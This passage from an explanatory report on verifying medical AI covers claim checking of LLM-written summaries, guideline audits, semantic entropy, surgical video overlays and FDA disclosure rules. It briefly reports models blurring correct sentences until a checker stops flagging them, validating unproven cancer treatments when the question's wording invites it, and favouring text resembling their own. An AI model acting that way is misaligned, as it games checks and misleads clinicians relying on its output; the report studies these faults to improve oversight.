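2. For each claim, search a trusted collection for relevant passages. A program turns the claim and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the claim's. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), where a and b are the two lists.
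3. Give a language model the claim and the passages, and ask whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. Rewrite the claims that failed, and check the new text again.

Each step can go wrong. When Llama extracted claims from a sentence that listed several tests and several negative findings, one claim was that an ultrasound scan of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Chung and colleagues call this nonsensical, since the scan can't show the eyes. If the search misses the one relevant note, a true claim may look unsupported. A mistake in judging a claim is worse when the fourth step is automatic, because the program then rewrites a correct sentence.

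### Comparing a summary with the patient's record

Chung and colleagues built a checker, also called VeriFact, that carries out the first three steps. It splits the patient's notes into short facts and compares each claim with up to 50 of them. They tested it on summaries for 100 patients from a public database of intensive care records. Three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements. The majority view was the reference standard, and extra physicians settled the cases where all three disagreed.

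For summaries written by Llama, VeriFact matched this standard on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because it was checked against a majority vote, which cancels out individual errors, while clinicians were checked against each other. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with one colleague.

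High overall agreement is also weak evidence that clinicians agree on which statements are wrong, because most statements in these summaries were supported. Among individual claims that at least one clinician judged unsupported, agreement between clinicians fell to 34%, about what it would be if the three had split two to one on every claim. The reference standard is therefore least reliable for claims that may be unsupported, which are the ones a checker most needs to judge correctly.

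VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things from the bedside and other wards that weren't in the database. It matched the standard on 79% of their claims, even when it only had to separate supported claims from the rest. A doctor who corrects a draft using what her patient has just told her may therefore set off false warnings. VeriFact also can't detect omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true.

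### Finding what a summary left out

A checker can look for omissions if someone specifies beforehand which facts the text must contain. In MedFactEval, Grolleau and colleagues' system, a physician writes down three facts that a summary must include. Ten language models then vote on whether each fact is there.

To test the vote, seven physicians checked 60 summaries for the same facts. The study measured agreement with kappa:

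κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The panel of models scored 0.81 on GPT-4o's summaries and 0.75 on DeepSeek-R1's when compared with the majority of the seven physicians. On GPT-4o's summaries, a single physician scored 0.67 on average when compared with the other six. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the panel was about as reliable as one physician but not clearly better.

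The method works because checking whether a summary mentions the skin cancer is easier than checking whether anything is missing. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five models judged answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched clinicians 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68% of the time on whether it left something out.

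MedFactEval will miss any important fact that nobody listed. In the study, physicians took the key facts from discharge summaries that doctors had already written, but in daily use a clinician would have to supply them herself. She can also use the idea without software by writing down three key facts before she opens the draft and then checking whether the draft includes them.

### Retrieval and citations

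Many tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents before they answer and add the passages they find to the model's instructions. This can supply newer information than the training data contains and give the reader a source to open, but the model may still write a sentence that the source doesn't support.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends asking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists. A system called SourceCheckup checks for support by comparing the medical statements in a model's answer with the sources cited for them. Answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

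References can be wrong in several ways. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, distinguishes real sources that don't contain the claim from links that lead to a different source than the one named. In the second case, the linked page may still contain the information, so a wrong reference doesn't prove that the claim is false.

Finding the right passage afterwards is also difficult. Vladika and colleagues asked GPT-4o which guideline passage best matched each fact in an answer. Its first choice was correct in 75% of cases, and the correct passage was among its top three in 92%.

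No program can fully determine whether a source is adequate for a particular patient. A trial in 50-year-olds may support a sentence about a drug but still be a poor guide for an 88-year-old woman with failing kidneys. A passage on the right subject can also persuade physicians to accept a wrong answer, as happened in the dermatology experiment described earlier.

### Checking answers against guidelines

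Vladika and colleagues ran all four steps on GPT-4o's answers, with up to three rounds of correction. They tested the system on two sets of cancer questions, a set of neurology questions and 40 real cases from a tumour board, where specialists meet to plan treatment.

| | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
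| Flags that were correct | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Invented facts caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, tested on the questions the researchers had used to tune the system. On new questions, GPT-4o caught fewer than half of the invented facts, but each set contained only about ten or fewer, so these percentages are rough.

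The tumour board result is more encouraging, because half of the answers improved and these cases were the closest to real practice. However, only one medically trained scientist, working under supervision, judged whether the answers had improved. The correction process also used about ten times as much text processing as the first answer. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4o gained more from criticising and revising its own answers than from claim-by-claim checking, although GPT-4o also scored the results. Small models gained more from claim-by-claim checking.

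### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Most studies of such systems count every flagged claim as an error. In a preprint, Masimov and colleagues tested this assumption by reviewing every claim their checker flagged on its first pass. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Of these questions, 100 described patients from published case reports and 60 asked for facts such as thresholds.

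GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences, without access to the guidelines and with instructions not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each answer into claims and compared each guideline claim with five passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that failed, in up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran everything three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

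| Result of the audit | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim was right and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Only about half of the flags were true errors, with little difference between the four search methods (45% to 51%). Many flags concerned the same claim, and the 284 true errors included only 59 distinct ones. Two thirds of these involved a wrong number or a recommendation stated too strongly or too weakly. In 6 of the 59, the answer attributed something to a part of the guideline that did not contain it.

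One run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times. But each run seems to have started with a new answer from GPT-5.4, so an error could go unflagged because the model hadn't made it that time. The study doesn't show how much a doctor would gain by checking one fixed draft three times. The percentages also leave out any error that no run flagged.

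Correction fixed many errors but introduced others. The checker still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%), usually because the checker had flagged a correct claim. Of 75 distinct correct claims that were flagged, 15 became wrong when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. In other cases, the model made a correct sentence vaguer until the checker no longer flagged it.

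Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. This figure is too low because it counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 that were wrong. One gave an atrial rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they picked the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That would be about 450 claims, or roughly one for every four answers, though the confidence interval runs from about 100 to 960.

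The medical judgements in this study depend on one internist, who is also a co-author. She confirmed the claims that the first audit had labelled as true errors, but not those it had labelled as the checker's mistakes, so if the auditors wrongly cleared some of the latter, more than half of the flags could have been correct. The results also cover only four guidelines in one specialty and models from one company.

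### Can one model judge another?

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and a stronger judge might do better. Masimov and colleagues gave the same flagged claims and passages to GPT-5.4, which confirmed 82% of the true errors but also 113 of the 235 false flags. Across all the claims that both models judged, whether flagged or accepted, the kappa for their agreement was only 0.505. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, which may have made it less likely to detect errors in them.

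Disagreement between judges can still help find errors. The physician reviewed 100 accepted claims. Of the 11 that GPT-5.4 had disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A hospital could have people review the claims on which two models disagree, although this evidence is based on only five wrong claims.

Several models voting together often agree with people more closely than a single model does. In Stenzl and colleagues' study, a panel of five models reached a kappa of 0.67 with the human experts, while the experts reached 0.43 with each other. But Genovese and colleagues describe a study of clinical summaries in which a single model prompted to reason step by step was more reliable than a panel. Models used as judges may also give higher scores to text that resembles their own. In one experiment outside medicine, GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above summaries written by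 people, even when human readers preferred the latter.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. According to *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, nobody can reproduce the study's exact results for this reason. Semantic entropy uses this variation to estimate how uncertain a model is, without needing a reference text.

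Suppose a doctor's software asks a model ten times how long a patient should take an anticoagulant. A second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "three months" and "12 to 13 weeks" count as the same answer. Seven answers mean three months, two mean six months and one means lifelong treatment. The entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

where p is the share of answers with each meaning, and a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the highest possible value. If all ten mean the same, the entropy is 0.

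High entropy is a good reason to look the answer up. Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent. If its training text came mostly from before a guideline changed, the model may give the same outdated advice all ten times, and the entropy will be 0 even though every answer is wrong. The incorrect threshold of 175 beats per minute also appeared in two different answers. Conversely, a question with several good answers may produce high entropy although none of them is wrong.

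### How the wording sways the answer

The wording of a question can change how accurate the answer is. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested 14 models in 2025 with questions about 15 standard and 15 alternative cancer treatments. They changed only a few words, such as "effective" to "ineffective". The share of unsafe conversations was 5.1% when the wording matched the evidence and 14.4% when it promoted an unproven treatment or cast doubt on a proven one.

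These rates overstate the danger of asking an ordinary question. Each conversation included a request to write promotional text, and this request accounted for 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure. Another model did the scoring, and in a pilot it matched the human classification only 73% of the time. The unsafe rate also differed greatly between models, at 0.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

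A doctor who doubts a model's answer often puts her doubt into the next question, and a question like "Surely this dose is too high?" invites the model to agree. She will learn more by asking "What is the usual dose range?" in a new conversation and comparing the two answers.

Missing details can be just as misleading. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), an imaginary patient who might be pregnant mentions taking "acne capsules", which are isotretinoin, a drug she should stop at once. When the researchers asked what further information was needed, GPT-4o's reply included a question about the acne medicine, but the reply from OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained for medicine, did not.

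### When errors enter the record

A checker that uses the patient's record as its reference will accept any error already in the record. Chung and colleagues point out that a mistake can remain in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in newer ones, and that VeriFact may retrieve the old version. Language models could make this problem worse, because they are now used to both write and read clinical notes.

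*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), a preprint, reports a test of whether an unsupported diagnosis carries over into a model's summary, using intensive care records from 300 admissions. One model inserted a tentative diagnosis that was absent from the record, then another model, Gemma 4, summarised the hospital stay. The insertion made the diagnosis appear in 25% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was one that seldom does. The other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31%.

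The summaries nearly always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, and standard quality scores didn't change detectably. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the insertions were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and he thought 5 of the 7 would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

The researchers inserted these errors on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real tools make them. But a real tool could make one if, for example, a doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" only because an anxious patient keeps asking about it, and the tool then lists recurrence as a diagnosis under consideration. Once later notes repeat the error, a checker will find several passages that support it, all copied from the same mistake. A doctor who sees an unexpected diagnosis in a summary should look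 for the scan, test result or examination behind it rather than count the notes that mention it.

### Does checking cost more time than drafting saves?

Careful checking by hand is slow. In Ryan and colleagues' study, three pharmacists took 18 minutes on average to verify 16 claims in one answer about isotretinoin. The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study spent 1,618 hours on about 39,900 judgements, or 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, a summary with 30 claims would take over an hour. A doctor who knows the patient can work much faster, but she can't check every claim thoroughly and still save time.

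The time left for checking is easy to work out:

claims she can check = (minutes to write it herself − minutes to read and edit the draft) / minutes per check.

If a clinician takes 15 minutes to write a summary and 3 minutes to read and edit a model's draft, the draft saves her 12 minutes. Looking up five claims at 2.4 minutes each would use all of that time. She should check the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as those about drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up appointments.

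Software is much faster. GPT-4o took 42 seconds to check the isotretinoin answer, which it had written itself, and its verdicts matched the pharmacists' on 86% of the claims. But it missed a dangerous inconsistency between the early advice to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and the concluding advice to stop immediately. On 20 short statements, mostly about drugs, GPT-4o's verdicts all matched the pharmacists'.

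Doctors currently rely on quicker methods. Those interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study in the United States and the Netherlands, said they trusted their gut feeling, reread the text, challenged the model with more questions and looked at its sources. Gut feeling works best on subjects a doctor already knows well, and it is unlikely to catch a heart-rate threshold that is off by five beats per minute.

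An automated checker should probably flag claims and leave the corrections to the clinician. In the cardiology study, each search method flagged about one claim for every three answers. Even if half of those flags are false, a doctor can compare the disputed sentence with the guideline passage in a minute or two, and she avoids the errors that automatic rewriting introduced. She still has to check the most dangerous claims, whether or not the software has flagged them.

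## What can a surgeon understand and check during an operation?

A surgeon who doubts a coloured outline on her video screen has a few seconds to check it, whereas a doctor who doubts a sentence in a drafted summary can open the guideline and compare. The surgeon's hands are also busy, and she can't take back a cut. But the outlined tissue is in front of her, and she can move it to get a better look.

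Most of the research concerns keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The gallbladder drains through the cystic duct into the main bile duct, and the surgeon must cut the cystic duct without damaging the main one. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major bile duct injuries at 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. They cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which were caused mainly by a visual illusion. Typically, the surgeon mistook the main duct for the cystic duct. Software that reliably distinguished the two ducts would therefore address the usual cause of injury.

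### What appears on the screen

An anatomy model colours in the gallbladder, a duct or an artery. A zone model marks where dissection should be safe and where it is dangerous. A critical-view model checks whether the surgeon has met three conditions before she cuts: she has cleared the triangle of tissue between the ducts and the liver, freed the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. Other models identify the current step of the operation or rate the surgeon's technique.

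An outline labelled "cystic duct" on surgical video is the model's output. It shows how the model classified the tissue but not why, just as the word "pneumonia" doesn't explain how an X-ray was read. *Unveiling the Algorithm* (Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats such outlines as a form of explanation. An explanation would need something more, such as a saliency map of the pixels behind the label, and saliency maps have the weaknesses described earlier.

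A surgeon can check the model's claim without any explanation. She can follow the structure labeled as the cystic duct to see whether it enters the gallbladder, pull the tissue in another direction, or look from the other side. These checks work well for structures in plain view, less well for a safe zone, which has no visible edge in the tissue, and hardly at all for a duct buried in inflamed fat. The buried duct doesn't appear in the camera image either, so an overlay that shows no duct there isn't evidence that the area is safe.

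### Safe zones and the critical view

*GoNoGoNet* is the best-known zone model. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Madani and colleagues took ten frames from each of 290 videos, all from before the surgeon clipped or cut the duct and artery. Three expert surgeons marked the anatomy and the safe and unsafe areas on each frame, and a fourth reviewed their marks. The safe "Go" zone lay near the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the unsafe "No-Go" zone lay deeper, towards the main bile duct and the vessels of the liver.

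Researchers score such a model by how far its zone overlaps with the experts' zone:

F1 = 2 × area marked by both / (area marked by the model + area marked by the experts).

Cosma and colleagues report scores of 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone in the developers' own data. In a later external test, these fell to 0.58 and 0.80. The model found only 52% of the experts' Go zone in that test, although its overall accuracy was 92%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the picture lies outside the Go zone. If the Go zone covers 8% of a frame, a model that marks no pixels as Go still classifies 92% of them correctly.

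Missing safe tissue makes a model unhelpful, but the more serious error is marking dangerous tissue as safe, which could contribute to an injury. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* lists a 2024 model for marking safe and dangerous zones. It found 82% of the area that experts had marked as safe (the Go zone), with a precision of 48%. About half of what the model marked as safe was therefore outside the experts' Go zone, though not necessarily in the dangerous zone.

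Researchers also ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Instruments touched tissue outside the model's Go zone more often in the operations with an injury. But some of the contacts that caused injuries were inside the zone, so a surgeon who had kept to the zone could still have injured the duct.

DeepCVS outlines the anatomy and assesses whether the three conditions of the critical view are met. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 71.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A later network that uses the sequence of frames reached a similar 70.3%. The outlines give the surgeon a partial check on DeepCVS, because she can reject an assessment that comes with a visibly wrong outline, but the assessment can still be wrong when the outline is correct.

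### Surgeons drew the right answers

The reference standard for these models is what surgeons drew or judged, because no laboratory test shows where a safe zone ends. The surgeons sometimes had to infer what the image did not show. For *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, surgeons marked an "alert zone" on images from 73 videos. One border of this zone depends on the junction between the gallbladder and cystic duct, which is hidden before dissection. The surgeons drew where they thought the junction was, partly by looking at later images from the same operation. This probably made their labels more accurate, but the model has to infer the junction's position from the early image alone.

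Annotators also disagree with each other. Cosma and colleagues describe a model that outlines the cystic duct and artery. They measure agreement between two outlines as the area inside both divided by the area inside either. The model scored 65% against the reference and human annotators scored 70% against each other, so the model's errors are not much larger than the differences between people. A model that scored far above 70% might partly have learned one annotator's habits.

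The display usually shows a single sharp line, so the surgeon can't see this disagreement. For the critical view, surgeons disagree most about whether the triangle is completely clear. If two of three annotators think it is, developers could record that split and train the model to reproduce it, instead of recording a plain "yes". Cosma and colleagues recommend such labels where the uncertainty is genuine.

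A zone is a convention about where to dissect, so even perfect agreement among annotators would not prove that it is safe. A surgeon's impression that an overlay looks right is even weaker evidence. An early landmark model had an average precision of 0.32 for the main bile duct and 0.07 for the cystic duct, on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet two experts accepted its landmarks in 22 of 23 test videos.

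### A safe zone that follows the instrument

Experienced surgeons keep their instruments and light on the area where it is safe to dissect, so a network trained on their videos can learn to mark tissue as safe because an instrument is next to it. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, tested a zone model for this shortcut. From 23 short clips, they picked pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. A model that ignored the instruments would mark nearly the same zones in both frames and score close to 1 for consistency. The tested model scored 0.87 on average and 0.67 on the worst clip.

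The researchers also digitally brightened parts of the predicted safe zone to simulate the surgeon turning the light. The model then labelled as safe an average of 5% of the pixels it had previously labelled dangerous.

As with the asthma pattern, an ordinary accuracy test would have missed both faults, because the test videos show the same expert habits as the training videos. To weaken the link, Protserov and colleagues pasted pictures of instruments at random positions into the training images. With two instruments per image, average consistency rose to 0.91, and consistency in the worst clip rose to 0.77. Random brightening during training reduced to 1.5% the share of pixels that switched from dangerous to safe. Accuracy on the standard test stayed about the same.

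The shortcut is probably most dangerous for trainees, whose instruments stray more often, although the researchers have not yet tested this. A surgeon could try a crude version of the instrument test by withdrawing her instrument before cutting and watching the zone. If the zone shrinks or moves while the tissue stays still, she has good reason to ignore it. If the zone doesn't change, she has ruled out this fault, but the zone could still be wrong for other reasons.

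### Results from operating rooms

Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on models that recognise anatomy or support safety in gallbladder surgery. Of these, 24 reached only proof of concept or internal validation, 8 reached external or similar validation, 6 described tests in operating rooms, and 1 followed a system after hospitals installed it. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

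One critical-view model ran live during 40 planned operations. It recognised the view in 33 of the 34 operations where surgeons reported it and rejected all 6 where they did not. The 100% specificity is limited evidence because it rests on only six operations. A model that wrongly approved a third of inadequate views would still reject all six about 9% of the time. The planned operations also included few badly inflamed gallbladders, which make the anatomy hard to identify.

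A model can have high accuracy but still get most negative cases wrong if the test includes few of them. One model that combined AI with a fluorescent dye detected the main bile duct in short video clips with 99% sensitivity and 94% accuracy. Only 31 of the 499 clips did not show the duct, and the model wrongly detected it in 25 of those.

After three hospitals installed a system called SurgSmart, scores for the quality of the critical view improved for 15 of 18 surgeons. There was no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. Work on other operations is at a similar stage. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a system that recognises 18 kinds of instrument and anatomy during stomach surgery and has run in the operating room. It recognises instruments, which surgeons seldom need help finding, more accurately than it recognises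 organs.

Tests on recorded video give some idea of how overlays affect decisions. In a randomised pilot, 90% of the incision sites surgeons chose were safe with an alert-zone display, compared with 58% without it. In another experiment, anatomy overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of those changes safer. The other changes, about 8% of all answers, were not judged safer. Surgeons in both experiments had no bleeding to control, so they could concentrate on the picture.

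In *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Resection*, Heiba and Kausar (2026) call a system "guidance" only if it gives surgeons information when they have a decision to make and researchers have tested its effect on decisions, workflow, safety or outcomes. A model that labels recorded video does not yet meet this definition, even if its labels are accurate.

### Skill ratings and their highlights

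Explanations may have a clearer use after the operation, when a surgeon has time to learn from them. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied SAIS, a system that rates stitches on video of robotic prostate removal. A low rating for needle handling should mean the surgeon grasped the needle three or more times before driving it through the tissue. She can check the rating by watching the clip and counting the grasps.

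SAIS also highlights the frames it gave the most weight, a measure called attention. To judge these highlights, two trained raters marked the parts of each low-skill clip that showed the fault. The researchers measured agreement between the highlights and the raters' marks by the area under the precision-recall curve. The raters typically marked about 30% of a clip, so random highlights would score around 0.30. At the University of Southern California, where the researchers had trained SAIS, its highlights scored 0.49 for needle handling and 0.43 for needle driving. They were better than random but would often have sent a trainee to the wrong moment.

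The highlights were also less reliable for some surgeons than for others. At the California hospital, they scored about 0.54 for surgeons operating on prostates of up to 49 ml and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. At a hospital in Gronau, Germany, both groups scored about 0.63. In Houston, the highlights scored higher for surgeons operating on larger prostates (0.63, compared with 0.58), but only five surgeons contributed videos there. In a training exercise with medical students, the highlights were less reliable for men.

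To improve them, Kiyasseh and colleagues developed TWIX, short for "training with explanations". It adds a component that predicts which frames the raters would mark. SAIS then learns to rate skill and predict the raters' marks at the same time. The system can show the surgeon either the new attention values or TWIX's predictions.

| Needle handling | Attention before TWIX | Attention after TWIX | TWIX's predictions |
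|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.677 |
| Gronau | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| Houston | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.697 |

When the researchers compared surgeons by prostate size, the score for the worse-off group rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 in California, 0.62 to 0.75 in Gronau and 0.64 to 0.80 in Houston. These starting values do not quite match the group scores above. Kiyasseh and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias. The worse-off group received better highlights, but the gap would not have closed if the other group improved as much. For needle driving, TWIX barely improved the highlights, although the skill ratings became slightly more accurate.

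Agreement with raters, like overlap with radiologists' outlines, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. This may not matter much for teaching, because a trainee who is shown her third grasp of the needle can learn from it even if the network based its rating on something else. It would matter more if a hospital used the rating to decide whether she is allowed to operate. Kiyasseh and colleagues had not yet tested whether the highlights help trainees learn faster.

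*Explaining a model predicting quality of surgical practice* describes a global explanation instead. The researchers trained a model on videos of 30 keyhole operations, then turned the patterns it had learned into eleven statements. One was that correct handling of the spleen is very important for a good view. Six experienced surgeons read the statements beside matching video clips and, on average, each agreed with seven. The disagreements are hard to interpret because the model may have learned a quirk of those videos, the statement may misstate the pattern, or the surgeons may have overlooked something true. Testing the disputed statements on new operations would help distinguish these possibilities.

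### Reasons or proof?

*Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents, 79% of whom had never used AI during an operation. The surgeons gave anatomy recognition the highest average score for usefulness (4.57), followed by risk detection (4.45). Guidance on decisions (3.51) and recognition of the current step (3.36) scored lowest. Surgeons may prefer help identifying anatomy over advice on what to do because they can inspect a highlighted structure themselves. About three quarters said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool.

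Brandenburg and colleagues argue that validation alone is not enough. Surgeons often have no time to question a recommendation, so they must be able to rely on it confidently. The paper argues that the model need not be perfectly accurate, but the surgeon has to understand why it produced an output and how uncertain that output is. If a surgeon uses a model to check whether she has removed all the lymph nodes in an area, she should know which structures the output depends on. Lopes and colleagues also call explainability a prerequisite in surgery.

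In *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke argue instead that a surgeon need not fully understand or explain the algorithm behind a recommendation during an operation, but does need to know that the tool works as promised.

The shortage of time supports Cahill and colleagues' argument. A surgeon who can't stop to question a recommendation can't stop to study an explanation of it, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that the explanation would expose a wrong answer. But no gallbladder model has yet met their condition. Proving that a tool prevents major injuries would also be expensive because they are so rare. If a tool halved the rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, a standard trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials can measure how often surgeons achieve the critical view, but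 an improvement in that rate would not establish that they injure fewer ducts.

Brandenburg and colleagues' request that models show their uncertainty is easier to defend than their request for reasons. A surgeon can read an "unsure" warning at a glance and respond by improving her view. The warning helps only if the model is wrong more often when it shows this warning, and Cosma and colleagues found that developers rarely report whether this is true. Lopes and colleagues accept that rigorous validation and monitoring may make some tools trustworthy even when their explanations are coarse.

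### Before, during and after

Explanations are easiest to use before surgery, when a surgeon deciding whether to operate has time to follow a readable risk calculator such as POTTER. For a video model, she should ask whether the developers tested it on whole operations kept out of training. Neighbouring frames from one video look almost identical, so a random split of frames can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Cosma and colleagues cite a model that scored 0.96 for overlap after such a split but missed large areas of anatomy on another hospital's images.

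She should also ask for results on inflamed and bleeding gallbladders and for examples of the model's typical mistakes. The hospital can then run a silent trial with its own cameras, as researchers did with a system called SurgFlow in three operations.

The surgeon can use a highlighted duct as a prompt to check the three conditions of the critical view herself. If the overlay does not match what she sees, she can hide it, improve the exposure, ask a colleague, use imaging, or switch to a safer operation that avoids the unclear area. Cosma and colleagues want displays to show no "green light" that seems to authorise cutting, and no output when the picture is poor. When no warning appears, the surgeon should be as cautious as she would be without the software.

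After the operation, software can help find the part of the video worth reviewing. The program EndoDigest cut a two-and-a-half-minute clip around the division of the cystic duct. In the first test, reviewers could assess the critical view in 91% of the clips. At four hospitals, only 75% of the clips documented it effectively, so a person still has to check them. Video feedback may also improve technique. In a coaching study listed in the systematic review above, the rate of achieving the critical view rose from 11% to 78% with AI feedback, a significant improvement over self-teaching.

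After an injury, investigators also need to know what the software displayed. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, proposes a log of the model's version, thresholds, outputs and refusals, and of occasions when the surgeon overrode it. To make tampering visible, the software gives each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1).

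The function H turns any data into a short code, or fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40 in the log, its fingerprint changes and no longer fits entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so an outside party should hold a dated copy of some of them. The software can write one entry per event in the background so that logging does not delay the video.

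Mastari runs a company that develops specifications of this kind, and the article reports no test of the proposal. Such a log could show that version 3 of the model labelled a structure "cystic duct" two minutes before the surgeon cut it, but not why the model produced that label or whether the surgeon looked at the label. If the hospital had also kept the video and that version of the model, investigators could run the same frames through it again, then remove the instrument from the images and see whether the label changed.

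## What must developers tell clinicians about a model?

A hospital can log a surgical model's outputs, but only the developer knows which patients' data the model was trained on, how it performed in the developer's tests and what changed in the last update. American and European law require developers to disclose some of this information. Neither requires them to build a model whose calculations a clinician can follow. The most detailed American disclosure requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

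### An exemption for software that a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as an electrocardiogram.
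2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes all software that reads X-rays and presumably all models that analyze surgical video. These remain devices regardless of any explanation provided with them. The fourth condition therefore matters mostly for software that works from records and text, such as a program that suggests treatments. Failing it doesn't make a program illegal, but the program loses the exemption and becomes subject to the FDA's requirements for devices.

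### What the FDA wants the clinician to see

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the tested patients resemble hers;
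- the relevant facts about the patient in front of her, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease qualifies for the exemption. The program names the guideline it applies, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and indicates whether expected data are missing.

A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly labelled its purpose. It meets the first condition because it uses the radiologist's report rather than the image. But the doctor can't tell which items in the record it uses, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. Better documentation would fix the first two problems. The third concerns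 a single recommendation for one patient, and the developer of a black-box model would probably fix it by adding a feature attribution.

### What changed in 2026, and what happens in an emergency

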